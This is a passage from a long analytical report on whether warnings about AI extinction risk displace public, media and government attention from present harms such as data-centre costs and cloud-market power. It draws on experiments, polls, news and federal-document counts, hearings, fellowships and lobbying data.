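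In Study 2, the rating for impact fell while the rating for likelihood, if anything, rose. This is also what one of the critics' arguments would predict. The AI Now Institute says that the promise of AGI makes any present harm look small. If the threat of extinction had the same effect, readers would still expect biased decisions and job losses but would think they mattered less.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It estimated a rise of 0.11 points, and the uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That range includes a small fall but not one of 0.42.

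The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, though the comparison is a little unfair because the fall stands out as the most extreme result of its kind. The studies also differed in ways that could matter. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was in the United States. Each person rated one randomly chosen immediate harm in Study 2 but all of them in Study 3, so the Study 3 result depended less on which harms people happened to rate. Study 3 was also larger, and for both reasons it deserves more weight, but it can't rule out an effect specific to Britain.

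### What the experiments leave open

The immediate harms in the experiments were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure attention to who owns data centres or to the market power of cloud companies. Study 2 included a question about the perceived power of AI, which is different from the power of its owners. After reading about extinction, someone could stay as worried about deepfakes as before but lose interest in a competition case against Amazon.

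They also did not test predictions of when AGI will arrive. Reading that AGI is three years away and will cure cancer might affect people quite differently from reading about human extinction, and the critics object to both kinds of headline.

The headlines also added little to what people had already seen. By February 2024 the pause letter was almost a year old, and the control group had seen the same news as everyone else. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, moments after people read them. If a year of extinction stories had already lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

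People can rate every problem a nine, so ratings may not show whether one concern displaces another. The research on climate change and COVID-19 found a much tighter limit on attention than on worry, and Hoes and Gilardi mostly measured something closer to worry. Studies 1 and 2 did ask people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice. Study 1 also asked whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and Study 2 asked about support for AI governance and policies, but the article gives no estimates for these questions. Its conclusion is about what people believe AI will do, and their support for a rule can change even if those beliefs don't.

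In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talk of distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title. According to a later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leave open how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators.

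There is much less evidence about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The second survey came after the pause letter, and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared while that survey was under way. Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly between the surveys, most of all among Republicans. The rise can't be credited to the warnings, because ChatGPT also appeared in that period, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that talk of extinction put officials off regulation. The policies they favoured concerned issues such as data privacy, unemployment and fairness. Officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, but they did have to make them wherever a developer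 wanted to build a data centre.

### Whether the same people worry about both

Several American polls in 2026 included questions about extinction or loss of control and also about data centres or AI companies. The published results usually give the total for each question but not how many people gave both answers. The totals still set a minimum for that overlap. If 73% of people hold one view and 74% hold another, at least 47% must hold both, because at most 27% can hold the second without the first.

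In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Nearly half of Americans, at a minimum, therefore hold both views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), from the same month, fewer people expected the worst, so the minimum overlap is much lower.

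| Poll | Extinction or control | Infrastructure or companies | Minimum who hold both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 73% concerned about human survival | 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders | 47% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | About 80% call keeping AI under human control highly important | Most say the same of minimising environmental harm | About 30% |
| ABC News | 33% see a high risk of extinction | 72% oppose a new data centre in their community | 5% |

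In the ABC poll, the share of people who both saw a high risk of extinction and opposed a local data centre could be anywhere from 5% to 33%. The party figures suggest it is well above the minimum. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction and 81% opposed a local data centre, compared with 34% and 76% of independents and 24% and 58% of Republicans. The groups that worry more about extinction also object more to data centres. This doesn't prove that the same individuals do both, but at least 21% of Democrats must, because the two shares add up to 121%.

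*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from AI. The researchers then looked for groups of risks whose ratings correlated above 0.5. Voters who thought monopolisation likely also tended to think other social and economic harms likely, and voters who expected catastrophes tended to expect a financial meltdown too. Most of these links were absent among the experts. The study is small, and it connects monopoly to extinction only indirectly, through economic harm, but it comes closest to testing whether fear of AGI and concern about market power go together.

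Even a strong correlation would not show that one worry feeds the other, because some people worry more about everything. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks, with 29% in a group labelled "Extreme Alarm". The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered speeding, drink-driving and other road dangers in its own community. Reading about superintelligence presumably doesn't make people more afraid of drunk drivers. A general tendency to see danger could also explain why the same people dislike data centres and fear extinction, and it could hide a small effect of one concern displacing the other.

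Changes over time are a little more informative. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects in September 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Warnings about AGI did not stop this concern from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

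Polls on local data centres are a poor guide to trends because their results depend so much on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed in a survey early in 2026. A Quinnipiac poll in March found 65% opposed, with electricity costs and water use the most common reasons, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Gallup's figure was seven in ten by May, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Yet a *Politico* poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found more people in favour (37%) than against (28%). Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Household costs evidently affect opinion a great deal, and a few headlines about extinction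 seem unlikely to affect it as much.

Pollsters have asked much less about market power. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,002 registered voters. In the ABC poll, 54% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. Both results suggest unease about corporate power, but neither shows whether people want a regulator to intervene in the cloud market.

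Voters can also fear extinction from AI without making it a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June. In that poll, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI. In March, AI ranked 30th out of 40 issues, though it was rising faster than any other, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a study for the advocacy group America Is All In.

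Few people ranked extinction among their main worries, so fear of it could do little to displace concern about other issues, at least before the warnings of September 2026. It could also do little to draw people to other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the theme least likely to mobilise them, while jobs and children worked best.

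### An experiment on infrastructure

A direct test would keep the random assignment that Hoes and Gilardi used and change what people read and what they answer. It would need at least five groups:

- a control group that reads news unrelated to AI
- a group that reads about the risk of extinction
- a group that reads predictions that AGI will arrive within a few years, with no mention of danger
- a group that reads about who owns AI's chips, data centres and cloud services
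- a group that reads about extinction in articles that also explain who owns the computers

Comparing the extinction group with the control group would test for crowding out. The last group would show whether AGI articles that also cover ownership raise concern about infrastructure, as Zhu's findings on the recession suggest they might.

Participants would rate their concern about electricity bills, data-centre sites and the market power of cloud companies separately, which would show whether their worry had changed. They would then divide 100 hours of a legislature's time among these subjects, AGI safety and several unrelated ones such as housing, to show what they would give up. The unrelated subjects matter because people might take time for AGI from them rather than from infrastructure. Researchers could also let participants choose which of several articles to read next, which measures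 attention more directly than asking about it. Finally, they could ask whether participants support specific rules, such as making data-centre owners pay for new power lines.

The effects would probably be small, so the samples would have to be large. Suppose that answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points at the usual threshold. Each group then needs

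*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 0.2² ≈ 2,450 people

Five groups would need about 12,250 participants, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across all three studies. Repeating the reading weekly for two or three months, and asking the questions again a month after the last reading, would show whether effects build up or fade.

Officials are harder to study because there are few of them. Hatz and colleagues reached about 500 local officials in each survey. If a sample of that size were split into two equal groups, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.6 points by the same calculation. Researchers could learn more from a group this small by measuring what its members do. They could send randomly chosen legislative offices a briefing on AGI, send the rest a briefing on an unrelated subject, and count each group's questions, hearings and amendments on cloud competition and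 electricity costs over the following session.

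## What news coverage and governance documents deal with

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about present harms, but newspapers and governments have limited space and time, so they could still neglect one subject for another. Researchers have counted the AI risks that appear in news articles and in US federal documents. Extinction and the environmental harm caused by data centres each take up a small part of both, and the federal documents hardly mention concentration of power.

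### AI risks in the news

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one negative effect of AI. GPT-4o then sorted the effects into categories. One article could belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

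| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation, unstable financial markets |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, violent content |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
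| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, use of energy and water |

Economic risks appeared in 25.3% of the articles, more than three times the share for existential risk. Critics who care about infrastructure can still point out that about 1,180 articles dealt with existential risk and only about 300 with environmental harm, the only category in the table directly about data centres and chips. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* calls the near absence of environmental coverage "perplexing", given how heated the debate over climate policy is.

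The table has no figure for market power. Allaham and colleagues had a category for risks related to structure and power, but they reported only six of their 12 categories, leaving out this one and others that GPT-4o was bad at recognising. Even for those six, the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. In a check against 1,060 effects that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o put about 15% in a plainly wrong category.

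The study also can't measure all talk of AGI. An article that only promises benefits reports no negative effect, so it would not be in the sample.

Infrastructure is probably under-represented too. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26% of the articles they had selected, largely because of paywalls, which are common at newspapers that report on business in detail. They also defined an effect as something an AI model or application does to people, so a story about a merger of two cloud companies, or about who pays for a new power line, might not contain one. Their sample ends three months before President Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project, so it misses most of the recent argument about data centres.

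Outlets that the ratings site Media Bias Fact Check classes as having a right-wing bias covered existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and environmental risk in 0.7%, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% for outlets with a left-wing bias. This is the pattern we would expect if extinction stories pushed out stories about infrastructure, but attitudes to climate change are a simpler explanation. An editor who thinks people exaggerate climate change has little reason to run a story about a data centre's emissions.

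Comparisons between regions give mixed evidence of crowding out. European outlets covered existential risk more than average, in 9.0% of articles, but they were also above average on societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks, so coverage of different risks seems to rise together there. African outlets covered existential risk least and societal risks most (55.6%), which suggests that the risks compete for coverage. Neither pattern is good evidence about cause, because the countries in each region differ in so many other ways.

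*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses different categories, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o applied these categories much more accurately, scoring 0.90 on a standard measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study.

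Of the American articles, 37.3% reported a socioeconomic or environmental risk, and 20.0% reported a problem with the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems. The socioeconomic figure ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa. These categories are too broad to show much about crowding out, because the socioeconomic one combines job losses with concentration of power and the environmental harm from data centres, and the safety one combines human extinction with ordinary chatbot mistakes.

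Allaham and colleagues found that, within the safety category, left-wing American outlets wrote mainly about unreliable systems, while right-wing ones concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or escape human control. The 20.0% is therefore an upper limit on the share of American coverage about loss of control, and the real figure is probably much lower. The study doesn't independently confirm the 27-country results, because it drew on the same news database for the same months.

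### More reports of harm, but not a larger share

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor called *AIM* that searches the news every day for harm from AI. It calls an event an "incident" if AI caused harm and a "hazard" if AI could plausibly cause it. By 5 December 2026, it had recorded about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes in *AIM* that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the same monitor, described the share as stable. Reports of harm have therefore grown about as fast as AI news in general, or slightly more slowly.

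Reported incidents are also rising in the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports from volunteers. According to Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, they rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024.

The OECD's monitor counts extinction warnings as hazards, so its falling share does not show that talk of extinction was displacing present harms. On 5 December 2026, for example, it recorded a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction within years. If warnings like this replaced reports of fraud one for one, the total would stay the same. The share would fall if news about products, investment and stock prices grew faster than news about danger of any kind.

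A comparison of incidents with hazards over time would be more informative, although many hazards have nothing to do with extinction. Recent hazards include military robots and threats to encryption. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes. Some themes gained share of the coverage over time, others lost it, and others came and went. The themes include child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, so present harms also compete with one another for attention.

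The monitor is a poor guide to the ownership of infrastructure. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the harms that count: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Market power is not on the list, so a cloud company could buy its main rival without creating an incident. The monitor did record a report on a Chinese distributor of Nvidia's chips, but the reason was that the chips might reach the Chinese military. It seems to cover control of hardware mainly when that control is a security problem.

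The OECD also began using language models to classify events in November 2024, and it is still reclassifying older events. Part of any long-term trend may therefore come from the change in method.

### What 684 federal documents cover

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as their proposal or enactment, was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They include laws, bills, regulations and executive orders. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored each document on 24 risks:

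- 1 if the document did not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentioned the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures
- 3, or "good coverage", if it set out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph

A document counted as covering a risk only if it discussed the risk itself. For example, a document that described how an agency would oversee AI did not count as covering "governance failure" unless it also explained how the oversight might fail.

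The table gives the results for the six risks most relevant to the dispute. The percentages in brackets are shares of all 684 documents.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage among those that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 21 (3.1%) | 1 (0.1%) | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (5.6%) | 2 (0.3%) | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) | 26% |
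| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.8%) | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (36.7%) | 41 (6.0%) | 16% |
| Security of AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) | 22% |

Two of the labels are easy to misread. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result, not to monopoly. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but also AI that helps people build weapons or hack computers, so many of those 123 documents may not be about loss of control.

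Critics of AGI talk can find support in these figures. Only one federal document in six years dealt with concentration of power in any detail. AI pursuing its own goals came up less than twice as often, but ten times as many documents dealt with it in detail. Federal authorities were much more likely to propose something specific when they wrote about a risk from advanced AI than when they wrote about concentration of power.

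Safety advocates can use the same figures to argue that loss of control is neglected. AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38 documents, the same number as environmental harm, and 646 documents don't mention it. If it were taking up space that would otherwise go to concentration of power, the documents that omit it should cover power more often. At most 21 of those 646 documents (3.3%) mention concentration of power, so leaving out loss of control evidently did not make much room for it.

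That comparison can't detect displacement that happens before anyone writes a document. A single count covering six years also can't show how a committee would otherwise have used its time.

Hung and colleagues suggest other reasons why some risks get so little coverage. Documents tend to cover risks that fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security. Social and economic risks involve disputes over who should gain and lose, and it is often unclear who is responsible for them. For instance, inequality and worse jobs appear in 36 documents, seven of which cover them well. The declining value of human work and creativity appears in 16, none of which covers it well. These explanations don't involve AGI, and they would apply to the ownership of data centres even if nobody had worried about extinction.

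The figures also fit the view that rivalry with China displaces both subjects. National security is the most often mentioned of the 14 sectors Hung and colleagues studied, appearing in 415 documents (61%). More than a third of the documents mention a race. However, the count of security documents is inflated. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive that supplied the documents splits large laws such as the annual defence act into separate entries. A defence act with 20 sections on AI could therefore count 20 times, while a short bill on data centres counts once.

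The scores are approximate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that worked on the classification, reports that the researchers chose Claude after comparing five language models with six human reviewers. The comparison used only six documents, a small test for a system that had to recognise 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document contains a lot of language about governance. That probably affects "governance failure" (267 mentions) most, but it could affect other risks too.

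CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the wider project has now classified over 1,000 documents. Concentration of power and environmental harm are again among the least covered risks. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding, because most of the documents are the same federal ones.

### What the archive leaves out

The main weakness of the federal figures is that the AGORA archive contains only documents that deal directly with AI. Its makers exclude general laws, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and tort law, because almost any law might affect AI in some way. The same rule excludes general antitrust, energy and planning law, and much of the governance of AI infrastructure happens under those laws.

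For example, a federal agency can block a merger between cloud companies under antitrust law that predates computers. A state utility commission can decide who pays for a new power line under its ordinary powers over electricity rates, and a town can reject a data centre under its zoning rules. None of these decisions would be among the 684 documents. The state and town decisions would also be excluded because Hung and colleagues included only federal documents. Their data therefore don't include the vote in Saline Township, Michigan, where local officials tried to stop a data centre.

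This biases the comparison against infrastructure. Few older laws deal with AI that escapes human control, so the archive should contain most of what federal authorities wrote about it. But more than a century of antitrust law deals with concentration of power, and nearly all of it is outside the archive. Someone who looked only at the table could wrongly conclude that the government had more rules for rogue AI than for monopolies.

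The exclusion doesn't explain everything, though. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, AGORA does include new rules and guidance that apply a general law specifically to AI. Federal guidelines on how merger law treats AI companies would qualify. Only one document covers concentration of power well, so federal authorities seem to have written very few such rules or guidelines on the subject.

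The scoring also measures concern about risks, not attention to infrastructure. An order to speed up permits for data centres is infrastructure policy, but it would get the lowest score on environmental harm if it didn't mention any. Infrastructure could therefore be near the top of the federal agenda as something to build and still hardly appear in these figures. House members mostly treated it as something to build at the 2025 hearing on China.

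Every document counts equally, so an ignored bill from one member of Congress has the same weight as a major executive order. A document can also cover a topic well without binding anyone. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a separate scoring of governance documents in which only 2% of the scores were for provisions with enforcement. Nearly all of those were in two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The post also argues that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. If so, companies' voluntary commitments can partly cover dangerous capabilities, but limits on market power have to come from governments.

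### Counts over time

Testing for crowding out requires counts from before and after attention to AGI rose. Federal bills on AI more than doubled from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to figures from the AI Index, an annual report on the field, cited in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025). With that much growth, a subject's share of the bills could have halved even if the number of bills about it didn't fall.

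In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) looked at how the balance between short-term and long-term risks changed. They searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three researchers read them and recorded whether each emphasised short-term risks, long-term (hypothetical or existential) risks, or neither.

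From 2022 onwards, the pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks. The distraction hypothesis predicts the opposite, particularly in Sweden, where the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the 2023 pause letter, is a prominent voice. But 74 articles over more than two decades is a very small sample, and only its last seven months came after the letter. In addition, the short-term risks that Bruinsma and colleagues discuss are ones like job losses, disinformation and bias, not the ownership of computing power.

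Two larger studies of the news show how hard it is to choose a baseline. Nguyen found that 47% of articles about AI explicitly addressed data risks, such as surveillance and cybercrime, but that mentions of risk fell in 2020 and 2021. That was before ChatGPT and the extinction warnings, so attention to present risks can fall for reasons other than AGI. Xian and colleagues found that coverage of generative AI rises in bursts after technical breakthroughs and during policy debates, so a new model could increase coverage of both extinction and data centres.

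The existing data would allow a better test. Allaham and colleagues' 16,312 articles cover 14 months before the pause letter and 20 months from March 2023 onwards. They average about 35 articles a month on existential risk and nine on environmental harm. With nine a month, researchers could detect environmental coverage halving for a year, but not falling by a tenth. They could also compare outlets that gave the warnings a lot of space with outlets that gave them little, to help separate the effect of the warnings from that of new models.

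The same test would not work for mentions of concentration of power in federal documents, although AGORA records a date for each document. There are only 21 mentions, or about 3.5 a year. Chance alone would produce a year with one mention or none about 14% of the time, so a sudden drop would be weak evidence of a change. Laws also take a long time to pass. Hung and colleagues found one provision that took 664 days from proposal to enactment, so if the warnings of May 2023 displaced a competition bill, the gap in enacted laws might not appear until 2025.

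## Who is heard, and who is funded

Money, staff and expert advice are limited, so work on AGI safety could leave less of them for the governance of AI infrastructure. According to Bristow and colleagues, people who work on present harms complain that those who fear extinction are better organised, recruit more students and get more allies into influential jobs. Some of those accused deny this. In Washington, companies have far more lobbyists than everyone else.

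### Witnesses at six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme, and looked for assumptions about AI that the participants shared.

The paper says that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but it gives two totals. The methods section counts 21 witnesses, while the findings say that ten of 16 came from industry. The appendix names 21 people, so the 16 appears to be an error. The appendix classes eight of the 21 purely as technology industry, three as industry and something else, and two as formerly in industry. Industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether the last two groups are included, which is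 large but not enough to justify "overwhelmingly".

Safety advocates were well represented at one hearing, where the three witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. Two other hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so attention to AGI did not exclude present harms. None of the six hearings was mainly about infrastructure. Microsoft and Nvidia each sent an executive, but nobody came from a utility, a union, a competition authority or a town with a data centre.

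Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The second was that AI is inevitable. Nvidia's William Dally said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause in development would happen. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies build technology that promotes American values and interests. One chief executive used it to warn senators against adopting Chinese-style regulation.

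These assumptions are mostly about AI in general. AGI comes up mainly in the paper's background section and in Russell's testimony, where he put its value at $14 quadrillion or more. The belief in great benefits could still make present harms seem worth accepting, as the AI Now Institute says the promise of AGI does. But the belief in inevitability also hurt safety advocates, since the pause was their proposal. Nationalism fits the view that rivalry with China displaces both subjects. Leach quotes representative passages without counting how often each assumption came up, so we can't tell from the study which most affected what the senators left out.

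### What people asked for in the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the full set by type of sender and outlook.

Almost all large technology companies wanted more public and private investment in computing and energy. Many also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and most preferred voluntary standards to binding ones. Civil-society groups asked for bias audits, legal redress for people harmed by AI, and more public say in what AI the government buys. They also tended to welcome state laws.

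Of the companies whose responses Carvão and colleagues read closely, only Anthropic and Intel were safety advocates. Anthropic, the industry's most vocal safety advocate, asked the government to test powerful models for national-security risks. It also asked for much more infrastructure, saying that by 2027 training a single advanced model would take about five gigawatts of power.

IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, extracted 4,784 recommendations from organisations' responses. Of these, 1,129 (24%) were about infrastructure and 605 (13%) were about gathering evidence of AI's risks. But most of the main infrastructure requests were for help with building it, through faster permits, federal land, narrower environmental reviews, chip subsidies and new power lines. Only one concerned who may use the infrastructure,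 and it asked for funding for a national programme that gives universities and start-ups access to computing power.

IFP also found that the leading AI developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks, so there is little sign here that they were using talk of catastrophe to distract officials.

Market power is not one of the five main themes that Carvão and colleagues identified. The dispute over open models, which anyone can download and run, came closest to that subject. Meta argued that such models let many developers use AI, not only the few companies with enough computing infrastructure to train it.

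About 93% of the responses came from individuals, and around 95% of those dealt with AI and copyright, far more than could have dealt with extinction. Carvão and colleagues excluded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", so their results may miss some brief opinions about where to build data centers.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses with the finished plan and found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns. The plan went further on permits for data centres than commenters had suggested, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*. This doesn't prove that the companies persuaded the administration, which may have agreed with them before it asked for comments.

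### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The best-known accusation about staff dates from October 2023, when *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the report. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees. Critics feared that this network would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

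Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Yet his subcommittee held entire hearings on journalism and deepfakes, and he dismissed the idea of a pause. The fellow may have influenced the choice of witnesses or the details of a bill, but evidently did not limit the subcommittee's work to AGI.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains fellows and helps them find placements in government offices. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder and had been an early backer of OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replies that it has no particular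 policy goals and does not screen applicants for ideology.

Even without such screening, a programme can favour some subjects by recruiting people with particular skills. Most of Horizon's early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, which are more useful for testing models than for setting electricity rates or judging a merger. The effect may outlast the placements. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

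Companies also seek out congressional staff. In 2026 a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the group included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. A trip is a much weaker form of influence than a year in a senator's office, but this one was more directly about infrastructure because the aides met companies that sell chips and cloud services.

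### Grunewald's check in 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, whose indicators Swoboda and colleagues cite, looked for signs that the year's attention to extinction risk had hurt people working on present harms. He worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp, but he reported evidence against his own conclusion.

He found no sign that their funding had fallen. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. In August 2023 the foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide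 on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have been visible yet.

On policy, Grunewald pointed to the parts of President Biden's executive order that address present harms and to bipartisan bills on issues such as privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. Britain's AI Safety Summit was evidence on the other side, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. He gave this less weight, since an international summit has good reason to choose global risks.

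Grunewald measured public attention using Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most subjects, including the AI Now Institute, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which he admitted was unrealistic.

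His results make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely. They reveal little about infrastructure, because none of his search terms was about data centres, electricity or cloud services, and the groups whose grants he listed work mainly on bias and other social harms.

### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying records do cover infrastructure. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of federal disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. The last column below is their data-centre figure divided by their total.

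| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Of whom on data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 68 | 5.1% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 74 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 153 | 4.9% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 406 | 11.4% |

In 2023, the year of the extinction warnings, the share of AI lobbyists working on data centres fell by about a third, although their number rose slightly. The drop is weak evidence of crowding out, because ChatGPT had just brought in hundreds of lobbyists on other AI subjects, and by 2025 the data-centre share was more than double its 2022 level. The search also misses lobbyists who wrote only "energy infrastructure" on their forms.

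More AI lobbying doesn't mean more support for rules. Tanglis and O’Grady found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying in 2025, counting a lobbyist once for each client. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the other 18%. The Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI issues, Microsoft 63 and Amazon 48.

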